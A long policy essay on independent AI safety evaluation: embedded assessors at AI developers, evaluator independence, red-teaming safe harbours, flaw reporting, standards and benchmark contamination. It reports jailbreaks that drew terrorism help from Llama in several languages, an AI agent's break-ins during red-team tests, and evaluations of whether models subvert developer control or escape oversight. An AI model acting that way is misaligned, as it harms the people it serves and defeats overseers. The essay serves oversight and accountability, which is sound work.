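OpenAI published its own principles four days later. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to fix any problems evaluators found before the findings were published. That is reasonable for a weakness that criminals could exploit. But a company could keep asking for more time, so evaluators need a deadline after which they can publish anyway.

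Agreeing on terms was difficult. Anthropic and OpenAI initially sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. But evaluators may need those secrets to judge the risk. A new training method, for example, may explain both why a model is better than its rivals and why it ignores instructions.

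### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October, OpenAI's dismissal of three employees led to a dispute over what staff may tell outside evaluators. An OpenAI spokesperson told CNBC that the three had violated company policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information" (*AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*). Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed OpenAI had dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote on X that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. OpenAI disputed this account and said it was committed to embedding assessors.

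Both accounts of the dismissals could be true. An employee may break a confidentiality rule by telling an evaluator something the evaluator needs to know. To judge whether OpenAI acted fairly, an outsider would have to see the messages and the policy, and know how the company had treated similar cases.

Whoever was right, the remaining staff had a reason to tell evaluators less. A developer can reduce this risk by stating in advance what staff may discuss and promising not to punish them for it.

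### What the contracts allow

Anthropic was the first to give an evaluator broad access. On October 15 it announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. A month later, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a non-profit research laboratory) and Goodfire (which studies the internal workings of models).

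The table compares four of the arrangements. The terms at Anthropic come from Reuters' reporting, and those at OpenAI come mainly from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes further terms that Apollo announced.

| Evaluator | Task | Limits on access | Limits on publication |
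|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Assess risks, incidents and company practices | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | No veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can question publicly |
| SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, at Anthropic | Review the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report | Narrow scope | Anthropic must approve publication |
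| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Find out whether models try to subvert control by their developers; six people for four months | Selected material and approved staff contacts | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Review OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour; six weeks from early December | A handful of models and selected tests | OpenAI can request redactions; no published results on models used only internally |

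OpenAI's arrangements fall short of what Altman promised. Transluce itself writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could read the company's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Boise State Public Radio, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation existed yet and that it expected to deepen its relationships with the assessors. It also said assessors could ask to speak to employees it hadn't approved in advance.

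The limits on conversations matter because documents contain only what somebody chose to write down. Apollo can publish what an employee says in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects the company from rumours. But if an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was off for a week, and no record of it survives, Apollo can report the gap only if OpenAI confirms it. Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something, so readers would at least know that information was missing.

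Transluce's agreement has a more serious restriction. Its staff will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but can't publish the results for that model. If they found dangerous behaviour, they could tell OpenAI and the independent safety committee of its foundation's board, which will receive the full report. They couldn't tell the public, even though the summer's incidents showed that an unreleased model can harm outsiders.

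METR's work at OpenAI will focus on the company's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards, and METR will set its own priorities within that run. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope was narrower than METR had proposed. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, so the magazine isn't disinterested, but the footnote and Transluce's own statement support its complaint about access.

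A lack of time can limit an evaluator as much as secrecy can. Mother Jones reports that the three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that the agents' results were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Giving evaluators more documents wouldn't help much without more people to read them.

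The first results from METR's closer access to Anthropic appeared on November 5, 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said the redacted information could help other developers move faster.

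METR listed the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly how much is missing. They still can't check whether the evidence supports the conclusions, so they have to trust METR's judgement. This is better than having to trust Anthropic's, provided METR is competent and independent.

### Who pays the evaluator

Money is one of the main threats to that independence. It has long been a problem in financial auditing, where companies choose and pay their own auditors. An auditor that gets most of its income from a few large clients may hesitate to upset them, and Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can follow. Conflicts of interest persisted even after the United States tightened its rules.

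Financial auditors nevertheless work under controls that AI evaluators mostly lack. In the United States, the law requires public companies to have their accounts audited, so a company that dismisses its auditor must hire another. A public oversight board inspects the auditors and can punish them. But an AI developer that dislikes an embedded evaluator can often let the agreement lapse and find another evaluator, or stop inviting evaluators. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar oversight body for AI auditors, standard contracts to stop companies shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers.

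Some evaluators avoid the problem of fees by refusing them. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, although OpenAI will cover computing costs and provide equipment and workspace. METR also accepts no compensation for its evaluations, but according to its *Featured Research*, companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have provided free access and model use. Even unpaid evaluators may need a company's permission to do the work, and may fear losing it after a harsh report.

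Anthropic will pay Accenture, a consulting firm, to evaluate its models through Accenture's AI business, Faculty. The two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture is big enough to survive losing one evaluation contract, while a small non-profit might not be. But Accenture also has other business with Anthropic to protect, the kind of relationship that the signatories of the Forum's letter wanted to exclude. Anthropic's own *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence among the qualities that evaluators need.

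Goodfire's role at OpenAI is closer to consulting. Its researchers will help monitor and debug training runs, and their main audience is OpenAI's own staff, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. This may make the models safer, and Goodfire will publish some findings. But a firm that helps correct a model's training is badly placed to judge whether the correction worked, just as an accountant shouldn't audit books she helped prepare.

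A common fund could weaken the link between an evaluator's income and its findings. Every large developer could pay into it, and an independent body could assign evaluators to companies for fixed terms. Developers then couldn't choose a lenient evaluator or stop paying a strict one. Contributions would probably have to be compulsory, however, because the developers with the most to hide would be the least likely to join voluntarily.

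### Testing without permission

Researchers who don't depend on a developer's invitation can avoid most of these conflicts. Anyone with an account can test a chatbot, publish the result and let others repeat the test. Data & Society hopes to involve more communities in red-teaming, which depends on this openness. For instance, a group of tenants could ask a housing assistant the same questions under different names and see whether its advice changes. The 2023 contest at DEF CON showed that members of the public can find failures quickly, though its organisers had arranged access with developers.

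Researchers need only black-box access to prove that a released product can fail. They can also send the same prompts to several companies' products, or to one product every month to see whether a repair lasts. They can often do this sooner than an evaluator who must first negotiate a contract, and the company can't redact their evidence.

Outside evaluators with only black-box access can't see why the product behaved as it did. If a chatbot refuses 1,000 questions about toxins, the model may lack the knowledge, its training may have taught it to refuse, or a separate filter may have blocked the answers. The difference matters if somebody steals the model and runs it without the filter. Black-box testing also can't reveal a model that the company keeps to itself, or whether the company's engineers knew about a failure before release.

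Even black-box tests may carry a legal risk. A researcher who tries to jailbreak a chatbot may be breaking the company's terms of service, and the company could close her account halfway through the study or threaten to sue. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and other researchers proposed a safe harbour for people who test in good faith and follow agreed rules. Developers would promise not to take legal action against them and to protect them from losing their accounts.

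One objection to the proposal is that a criminal could claim to be doing research. Developers could require researchers to register, but they would then be choosing their own critics again, so the proposal's supporters suggested letting independent bodies such as universities help decide who qualifies. Brundage and colleagues also favour safe harbours if researchers and auditors follow established good practice, but warn against creating a gap in which nobody is liable for real harm.

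A developer's promise also can't protect a researcher from legal action by others. Possessing sexual images of children can be a crime whatever a person's intentions, so a researcher who tests whether an image generator produces them may break the law if it does. Only governments can change that, and until they do, independent researchers will have to leave testing for some of the worst harms to organisations with special authority.

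### Getting a flaw to the people who can fix it

A researcher who finds a failure still has to report it, and the reporting channels aren't well suited to independent work. Only three of the 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues compared let people report anonymously. Nine allowed public disclosure, and eight coordinated with other organisations. Only one gave guidance on child sexual abuse material, which could be an offence to attach to a report as evidence.

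Longpre and several of the same researchers argued in 2025 that AI needed what software security had built up over decades: standard reports, disclosure programmes that protect those who report problems, and a way to pass a report to every company it concerns. Their FLARE-AI system, presented in June 2026, is meant to supply the standard reports and the way to pass them on. The first few answers a researcher gives determine which other questions appear. Only six fields are compulsory, a compromise between researchers who wanted a short form and developers who wanted enough detail to act. The system produces a standard report that the researcher can keep or send to several developers, coordinators and public databases at once.

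Sending a report to several recipients makes it harder to suppress. If only the developer has it, the developer decides whether anyone else finds out. If a public database and two competitors have it too, the developer will have to explain why it hasn't fixed a flaw that its competitors have fixed. But publishing every flaw immediately would help attackers, so researchers may need a coordinator to keep a dangerous report private while companies work on a fix, and to set a date for disclosure.

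A reporting system also can't make a company act. If an attack stops working, the researcher often can't tell whether the company removed the weakness or just blocked her wording. An embedded evaluator could look at the repair itself.

### Judging against a criterion

An embedded evaluator with good access could check most of the records that outsiders lack, such as the full list of findings. Independent researchers can check whether a repair holds in the released product and look for harms that neither the company nor its evaluators thought of. But even with full access, an evaluator would still need a criterion for how serious a finding has to be before a company should delay a release.

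In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models of mid-July had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR had seen a private version of the report and extensive confidential data, so black-box access can't explain the disagreement. METR noted that much of the redacted evidence in its related assessment had several plausible interpretations, and that both organisations were very uncertain about how to combine it.

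*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that the science of auditing is less developed than talk of auditing suggests. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control, and companies don't make standardised claims that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute. If evaluators have to rely on private judgement and the evidence stays secret, other researchers can't find the evaluators' mistakes or use the evidence to develop better standards.

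This is a good argument for publishing more evidence, but even without a complete science of risk, evaluators can already confirm that a test took place, that the company reported all its results, or that it kept a specific promise. The difficulty comes when they judge safety by the company's own policy. A financial auditor checks a company's accounts against published rules that the company didn't write, whereas an AI evaluator may have only the developer's policy, which the developer can make vague and later revise. The evaluator could truthfully report that a company had fully followed a weak policy, and a hospital deciding whether to use the model would still not know whether it was safe enough.

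## What public evaluation standards exist, and what can they settle?

A public evaluation standard can specify four things about a test: how testers carry it out, what the developer reports, who may do the testing, and what result is acceptable. Suppose a hospital wants to know whether a medical chatbot gives dangerous advice about overdoses. A rule on procedure might require 1,000 conversations with the released product. A rule on reporting might make the developer publish the number of dangerous answers, and a rule on testers might exclude the developer's employees. The hospital could then learn from a trustworthy source that the chatbot gave three dangerous answers. It still wouldn't know whether three is too many unless a rule on results also set a limit.

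The table sorts the main instruments by which of these four things they cover. The instruments include documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and NIST, European and American rules, and a voluntary accord. None sets a numerical pass mark for red-teaming.

| Instrument | Testing procedure | Reporting | Who may test | Acceptable result | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
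| ISO/IEC 42119-7, on red-teaming | Guidance | Guidance | Not in the published scope | Not in the published scope | In development since April 2025; still an approved project in August 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 42119-8, on systems that generate text | Requirements and guidance | Best practices | Not in the published scope | No minimum numbers | In development; a working group had a draft by June 2026 |
| NIST AI 600-1, the generative AI profile | Suggestions | Suggestions | Suggestions | Left to each organisation | Published July 2024; voluntary |
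| NIST AI 800-2, on benchmarks | Draft practices | Draft practices | Open | None | Comments on the draft closed in March 2026 |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Evaluation, including adversarial testing | Reports to the EU's AI Office | Outside evaluators, with exceptions | Criteria the developer sets | Duties since August 2025; the code is voluntary |
| California SB 53 | The developer's own | Public safety framework and release reports | The developer discloses any use of outsiders | Thresholds the developer sets | In force since January 2026 |
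| New York RAISE Act | The developer's own | Safety framework and incident reports | No general outside test | None | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Annual audit | Audit findings | Independent auditors | No pass mark | Sets 2028 for the first audits |
| California SB 813 | Set by private bodies under state approval | Reports to the state | Approved private bodies | Certification | Bill introduced in 2025 |
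| California AB 1405 | None | Audit reports | Auditors on a state register | None | Bill introduced in 2025 |
| White House accord | Internal controls | No detailed template | An outside auditor | None | Signed September 29, 2026; voluntary |

### International technical standards

ISO and its electrotechnical counterpart, the IEC, write standards through committees of national bodies. Companies don't have to follow these standards unless a law or contract requires it. The planned ISO/IEC document on red-teaming, ISO/IEC 42119-7, is a technical specification, a type of document meant for fields that are still developing.

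The published scope in *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7*, a page from the Serbian standards institute (ISS), covers definitions, risks and attack methods, planning, the reporting of findings, and where red-teaming fits in a system's life cycle, for every type of AI system. It overlaps with much of the question bank that Feffer and colleagues proposed, and common definitions would help a field that has never had them. But the scope promises only guidance, which companies can ignore and which doesn't set a test they could fail.

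Progress has been slow. ISO registered the project on April 15, 2025, and sixteen months later the German institute DIN's project page, *Artificial intelligence*, still numbered it as an approved work item. By comparison, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra eleven weeks apart. A standard tied to one model's weaknesses would be out of date long before a committee could agree on it, so a slow committee does better to write rules about method and reporting.

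The companion project, ISO/IEC 42119-8, covers systems that take text prompts and produce text. Singapore proposed it, and EnterpriseSG's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) calls it the first international standard of its kind for testing generative AI. Delegates from more than 35 national bodies were due to discuss it in Singapore in April 2026. By June, ISO listed it as an approved project with a working group's draft.

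The proposed ISO/IEC document will contain requirements and guidance for both benchmarks and red-teaming. It covers attacks made through prompts, according to BSI's *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8 Artificial intelligence*, the British standards body's notice of the proposal. It leaves out attacks such as data poisoning, in which someone tampers with the training material. A company could therefore follow the whole document and still not know whether an outsider had corrupted its model.

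The proposal also deliberately sets no technical minimums, such as a number of prompts. This is reasonable, since 500 prompts may be plenty for one risk and far too few for another, but it limits what compliance can prove. If one company sends 50 independent prompts and another sends 50,000, and neither sees a failure, the 95 per cent upper bounds on their failure rates are about 6 per cent and 0.006 per cent. Both companies might meet the standard. The reporting rules are therefore more important than the certificate, because readers need the number of prompts to tell the two results apart.

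ISO has already published a more general part of the series, ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, which gives an overview of testing AI systems (ISO, 2025). It came out in November 2025 and costs 159 Swiss francs. A developer won't notice that price, but a tenants' group that wants to check a housing chatbot might, so the standard is less public than one that anyone can read for free.

Security specialists see a need for more demanding rules. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 experts ranked possible projects and put specifications for top-tier AI security red-teaming second for cost-effectiveness. The specifications weren't among the ten projects they ranked most important, though auditing protocols were. The experts apparently thought that such specifications would do a lot of good for their cost, but weren't the most urgent need.

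The ranking is reasonable evidence of what people in the field want, but the study's interviews and workshop were designed with help from Irregular, a company that sells red-teaming and could profit from the paper's recommendations. Three of the paper's writers work for Irregular, which also ran the tests in which Claude broke into three organisations. The paper discloses the possible conflict of interest, and RAND, the research institute where several of the other writers work, had independent reviewers check for bias.

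### NIST's guidance

NIST published its generative AI profile, AI 600-1, in July 2024. It lists twelve kinds of risk, from help with weapons to invented facts, and suggests actions, including red-teaming, that an organisation might take against them. The profile helps organisations decide what to look for, but each one chooses which suggestions to follow and how much risk to accept.

NIST's AI 800 series is more specialised:

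- AI 800-1 is about preventing the misuse of powerful models. NIST's *Guidelines* (2024) shows a second draft, open for comments until March 2025.
- AI 800-2 is about benchmarks for language models. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* asked for comments on a first draft by March 31, 2026.
- AI 800-3 is about statistics. NIST tried out a method for measuring the uncertainty in benchmark scores, using results from 22 leading models on three benchmarks.
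- AI 800-4 is about monitoring after release. NIST drew it from workshops with practitioners and a review of research.

The second draft of AI 800-1 came out days before President Trump revoked the executive order behind it. The later documents deal mostly with measurement that a program can repeat. An international guide published in July 2026 by NAAIMES (2026), a network of government bodies that evaluate AI, has a similar gap. It excludes red-teaming and the interpretation of results from its scope.

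Rules are easier to write for a fixed set of test items than for a red team that changes its approach as it learns. Developers often cite red-teaming as evidence of safety, but outsiders have fewer agreed rules for it than for any other kind of testing.

NIST is also moving towards tests that each organisation designs for itself. In August 2026 it published a draft called AI 200-2. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes the draft's four-stage method for building an evaluation from a choice of events and tools. Comments closed on October 6, according to NIST (2026). A hospital could use such a method to test a chatbot on its own patients' questions, which would be more relevant to it than a general score. But if each hospital built its own test, their results would not be comparable.

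After the summer's break-ins, NIST and two federal security agencies issued ten practices for responding to AI incidents during training and testing. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that these include watching for unexpected activity, confirming containment before agents resume work and notifying the government. The practices are voluntary, so they do not require a company to notify the government promptly.

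### NIST's exercises of 2024

In autumn 2024 the non-profit Humane Intelligence ran two linked red-teaming exercises with the US government. The report on one was published, but the report on the other, which revealed more serious problems, never appeared.

The public red-teaming exercise was part of a NIST pilot called ARIA. Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025), in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, write that any adult living in the United States could join, and that 457 people enrolled. They attacked chatbots online in September and October. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, report that five organisations had submitted seven applications to the pilot.

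NIST avoided the usual conflict between openness and security by choosing harmless targets. Testers tried to make a television guide reveal plot twists, a meal planner ignore an allergy, and a travel assistant state falsehoods confidently. The spoilers stood in for private or dangerous information. NIST (2025) could therefore publish the red team's full instructions, fixed prompts, and questionnaires without helping attackers. The design's weakness is that an assistant may protect plot twists badly and weapons recipes well, or the reverse, because its developer trained it much more on one than the other.

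The report gives example results for three application-task pairs, each with a risk score out of ten (higher is worse). NIST warns against comparing the applications because their tasks differed, but readers can compare the test methods used on the same application.

| Application | Fixed prompts | Red-teaming | Trial by ordinary users | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel assistant | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
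| Television guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

The travel assistant looked almost harmless on fixed prompts and worse under attack. The meal planner did worst on the fixed prompts, which included a request for burgers "the more raw, the better". We can't conclude much about the products from three to eight prompts per task, but the scores illustrate why a standard that required only one method could miss a lot.

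The three examples also show how much the overall score depends on the scoring rule. In each one, the overall score equals the worst of the three component scores. If NIST had taken the average, the meal planner would have scored 4.2 instead of 6.3. Readers who prefer an average can calculate it, because the procedure and component scores are public. Neither score is enough to decide whether anyone should use the meal planner, because NIST set no limit for an acceptable score.

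The other exercise took place in October 2024 at CAMLIS, a security conference in Arlington, Virginia. Kennedy and colleagues write that the organisers chose the testers from the 30 highest scorers in the online pilot and split them into two teams. Four companies submitted products, which the testers examined for six kinds of risk. The testers also had to judge whether AI 600-1 was useful as a guide to red-teaming, so the exercise tested a public standard as well as the products.

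Testers found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, which summarises an August 2025 investigation by *Wired*. They got Meta's Llama model to explain how to join terrorist groups by writing to it in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati. Other systems disclosed personal data or helped with cyberattacks. Some of the NIST profile's categories were reportedly too vague to use.

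A participant's blog post, *unofficial publication* (2025), confirmed that the group's report "was never published". The reason is less certain. People familiar with the matter told *Wired* that officials held the report back to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST employee said that such studies were also hard to publish under President Biden. NIST and its parent department declined to comment. The organisers' paper identifies the government partner only as "undisclosed" and does not list the failures.

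Whatever the motive, the results were not published, even though the testing used public money and a public framework. Users of the four products couldn't learn which weaknesses affected them, and other developers couldn't check for the same ones. NIST also lost a chance to correct its profile publicly, using evidence from people who had tried to use it.

A reporting rule could limit this danger if it applied to governments as well as companies. Before the exercise, the organisers could announce a publication date and list the only reasons for withholding details, such as a weakness the developer hasn't fixed yet. An official who wanted to suppress the report would then have to break a public promise rather than quietly leave the draft unpublished.

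Governments can also change what a standard covers. A presentation by NIST (2026) lists the agency's tasks under the administration's AI Action Plan, including removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its risk framework. A company that follows the new version could stop testing for political falsehoods and still truthfully say it follows NIST, so users need to know which version the company means.

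### Rules in Europe

Technical standards describe good practice, while laws can require it. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) points out that voluntary guidance may explain a practice more fully than a statute does, yet carry no penalty for a company that ignores it.

The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. It requires developers of the most capable models, which it classes as posing "systemic risk", to evaluate them, including by carrying out and documenting adversarial testing. But it doesn't specify how many attacks are enough or how many may succeed.

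A voluntary code of practice gives more detail, and developers can sign it to help show that they comply with the Act. Signatories promise to evaluate their models with suitable methods, which may include red-teaming, and to do some open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. They also send the EU's AI Office a report on each model, but publish a summary only where this is needed to assess or reduce the risk.

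The code also requires signatories to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate a model in addition to their own staff, with two exceptions. A developer does not need outside evaluators if the model is at least as safe as a similar model that has already been through the process. It can also proceed without them if it looked early enough for qualified evaluators, for instance through a public call open for 20 working days, and found none, but it must then take the extra uncertainty into account.

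Both exceptions make sense. Testing a trivial update from scratch would waste scarce experts' time, and a developer can't hire evaluators if none are available. But a reluctant developer could exploit both exceptions. It judges first whether two models are similar, and it could offer terms so unattractive that no good evaluator applies. The AI Office would need to see the call for evaluators and the replies to tell whether there was a real shortage or the terms had put people off.

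The code comes closer than most instruments to requiring a result. A signatory must define levels of risk in advance, decide which are acceptable, and hold back any model that exceeds the acceptable levels. But each developer sets its own levels, so two companies could find the same danger in equally capable models and reach opposite decisions while both following the code.

### Rules in the United States

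The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI, so states have written most of the binding rules. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is mainly a disclosure law. Large developers of the most capable models must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. When they release a model, they must publish a summary of their assessments and describe the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state.

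SB 53 doesn't require an outside test or a particular result. Its most useful provision for readers of system cards may be its ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. "Misleading" might cover even a true statement, such as that a model underwent 400 hours of red-teaming for biological weapons risks, if the company omitted that the team had tested a different version. Proving that the statement was misleading would require obtaining the testing records.

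New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). It too relies on published safety frameworks and incident reports. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have forbidden a developer to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That would have been a rule on results, but a vague one, because a court would have had to decide what was unreasonable, perhaps after the harm had occurred. The final act follows California's approach more closely.

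Illinois SB 315 requires annual independent audits starting in 2028. These audits could close an important gap in the disclosure laws, because an auditor can compare a company's statements with its records. How much an audit settles depends on whether the auditor applies outside criteria or only the developer's own framework.

Two California bills introduced in 2025 deal with AI auditors. One of them, AB 1405, would create a state register of auditors and a way to report their misconduct. This would make it harder for an auditor with a bad record to start afresh with a new client, though the bill would not require tests or results from developers.

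SB 813, as introduced, would let the state approve private bodies to certify AI systems. Certified developers would gain some protection in lawsuits over harm their products cause. The bill is attractive because specialists could update their criteria faster than a legislature could. But developers would choose and pay their certifiers, which may favour lenient ones, and the legal protection would make a lenient certificate more valuable. The state would have to inspect the certifiers and be willing to withdraw its approval.

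Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord in September 2026, agreeing to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord is not legally enforceable, and it sets no common test or acceptable level of risk. It may improve oversight inside the six companies, but customers can't use it to compare the companies' models.

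### What went wrong with SWE-bench Verified

Companies that oppose fixed public tests have a strong example in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of programming ability. It consists of 500 problems from real software projects. A model reads a description of a fault and changes the code, and automated checks then test whether the repair works. OpenAI released this version in 2024, after programmers screened a larger set for faulty problems. AI developers soon cited their models' scores in nearly every launch.

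In February 2026 OpenAI said that the benchmark had lost its value. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* gives two reasons: leading models had seen some of the problems in training, and OpenAI found that at least 59.4 per cent of 138 problems that models often failed had checks that rejected correct solutions. In September the research group Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed".

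At least 82 of the 138 problems, or about 16 per cent of the full set, were faulty. A model that solved every problem correctly, but in ways the faulty checks rejected, would score only about 84 per cent. A model that had seen the expected answers could score higher by repeating them.

Leaked problems can also reverse a ranking. Suppose one model can solve 74 per cent of new problems and has seen none of the benchmark. Another can solve only 70 per cent but has memorised the answers to a fifth of the benchmark. The second model will get all of that fifth right and 70 per cent of the rest, so it will score 76 per cent and rank above the first.

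A safety standard built on such a test could be worse than none. If a law required a score of 80 per cent on a fixed public list of dangerous requests, a developer could pass by training its model to refuse those requests and little else. Certification would then show only that the model had memorised the list. The test would also become outdated as attackers invented new methods.

People could find the faulty checks in this example because the problems and checks were open to inspection. A developer's private benchmark may contain just as many errors, and outsiders would have no way to discover them, so the example doesn't support leaving tests to the companies. The contamination came from publishing the test items, but evaluators can publish the procedure, scoring rules and results without them.

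### Public rules with secret questions

In school examinations, everyone knows the syllabus, the time allowed and the marking scheme, but the candidates don't see the questions beforehand. In July 2026, NIST began a similar programme, *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, in which developers volunteer models for testing on data that NIST keeps in a closed environment. The first tasks involve images in quantum science, genomics and public safety, so the programme doesn't yet test safeguards against attack. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* connects the programme's launch with the demand for independent testing that followed the attack on Hugging Face.

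Test questions are harder to keep secret with chatbots than with schoolchildren. If the examiner sends questions to a model on the developer's servers, the developer receives every one and could save them and train its next model on the answers. The examiner can prevent this by running a copy of the model on its own computers, but developers fear that the model, their most valuable asset, could be stolen. Otherwise, the examiner has to use each question only once or have an auditor confirm that the developer deleted the records.

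An independent party also needs to hold the questions. If a developer holds them, outsiders must again take its word. If a government holds them, it could misuse them or suppress the results, as the unpublished exercise of 2024 suggests. It would help to have one body write the questions, another run the test, and both keep copies of the results.

Replacing questions regularly limits the damage from leaks. An examiner with 1,000 questions could replace 250 every year and publish the retired ones with their scoring rules. Researchers could then look for faulty questions, as they did with SWE-bench Verified, and the examiner could correct earlier scores. To keep scores comparable from year to year, the examiner would run some older models on the new questions. If a model that scored 80 per cent last year scores 65 on the new set, the new questions are probably harder or the old ones had leaked.

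Comparing a model's results on published and secret questions of equal difficulty would help distinguish between these explanations. A model that refuses 99 per cent of dangerous requests on the published list but 85 per cent on the secret list has probably learned the published questions. The developer could then fix the model's training before anyone relied on the 99 per cent figure.

### Compliance without safety

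Even a test with secret questions can reward narrow safety. A chatbot may refuse every direct request for a poison and still help someone who spreads the request over ten harmless-looking messages. Developers will work on whatever the standard measures, and a manager with a limited budget may stop paying for other tests once the product has passed. The charge of security theater can therefore apply to public certificates as well as to private red-teaming.

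One remedy is to require a search for failures as well as a fixed test. The standard would specify the conditions of the search and leave the attacks to the testers. For instance, it could require ten working days of testing by people the developer didn't choose, access to both the bare model and the finished product, and a full list of confirmed failures. It could also require the team to attack a model with a known weakness first, as a positive control.

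NIST's pilot shows that it is practical to give all testers the same instructions and targets while letting each one invent attacks and change strategy. The Singapore government and Humane Intelligence went further with an exercise covering nine countries and languages. Kennedy and colleagues report that it produced useful data for building new benchmarks. Open-ended testing can therefore supply questions for the next fixed test, so that it reflects what attackers and ordinary users actually do.

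Two teams given the same ten days for a required search may differ greatly in skill, so a company that draws a weak team will look safer. The regulator could rotate teams, or sometimes send two teams to the same product and check how much their findings overlap. If the teams find completely different failures, there are probably many more that neither has found. A small developer may also struggle to pay for the search, so a rule could scale the requirement with the number of users and the seriousness of the danger.

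### Who decides what is safe enough?

These designs can settle factual questions, such as whether a particular team tested a particular version for ten days and found four serious failures, two of which the developer had repaired by release. They can't settle whether a model should be released, because people who agree on the number of failures may still disagree about how many are tolerable.

A pass mark is easiest to justify when a single confirmed failure is clearly unacceptable and testers can trigger one fairly quickly. For example, a rule could forbid releasing an AI assistant with email access if outside testers can make it send a user's passwords to a stranger. Failing that test would be a clear reason to delay release, although passing it wouldn't prove that the assistant was secure.

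Limits are much harder to set for rare disasters, which no practical number of trials can rule out, and for harms that come with large benefits. A chatbot that discusses overdoses frankly may help many nurses and occasionally endanger a patient. Red-teamers can estimate parts of this trade-off, but they have no special authority to decide whether the benefits justify the harm.

Developers mostly decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, through thresholds in their own policies. A public body could set the limits after hearing from the people who would bear the risk, give its reasons, and revise the limits as evidence comes in. It would sometimes choose badly, but a nurse or patient who thought a limit was wrong would know what it was and whom to ask to change it.
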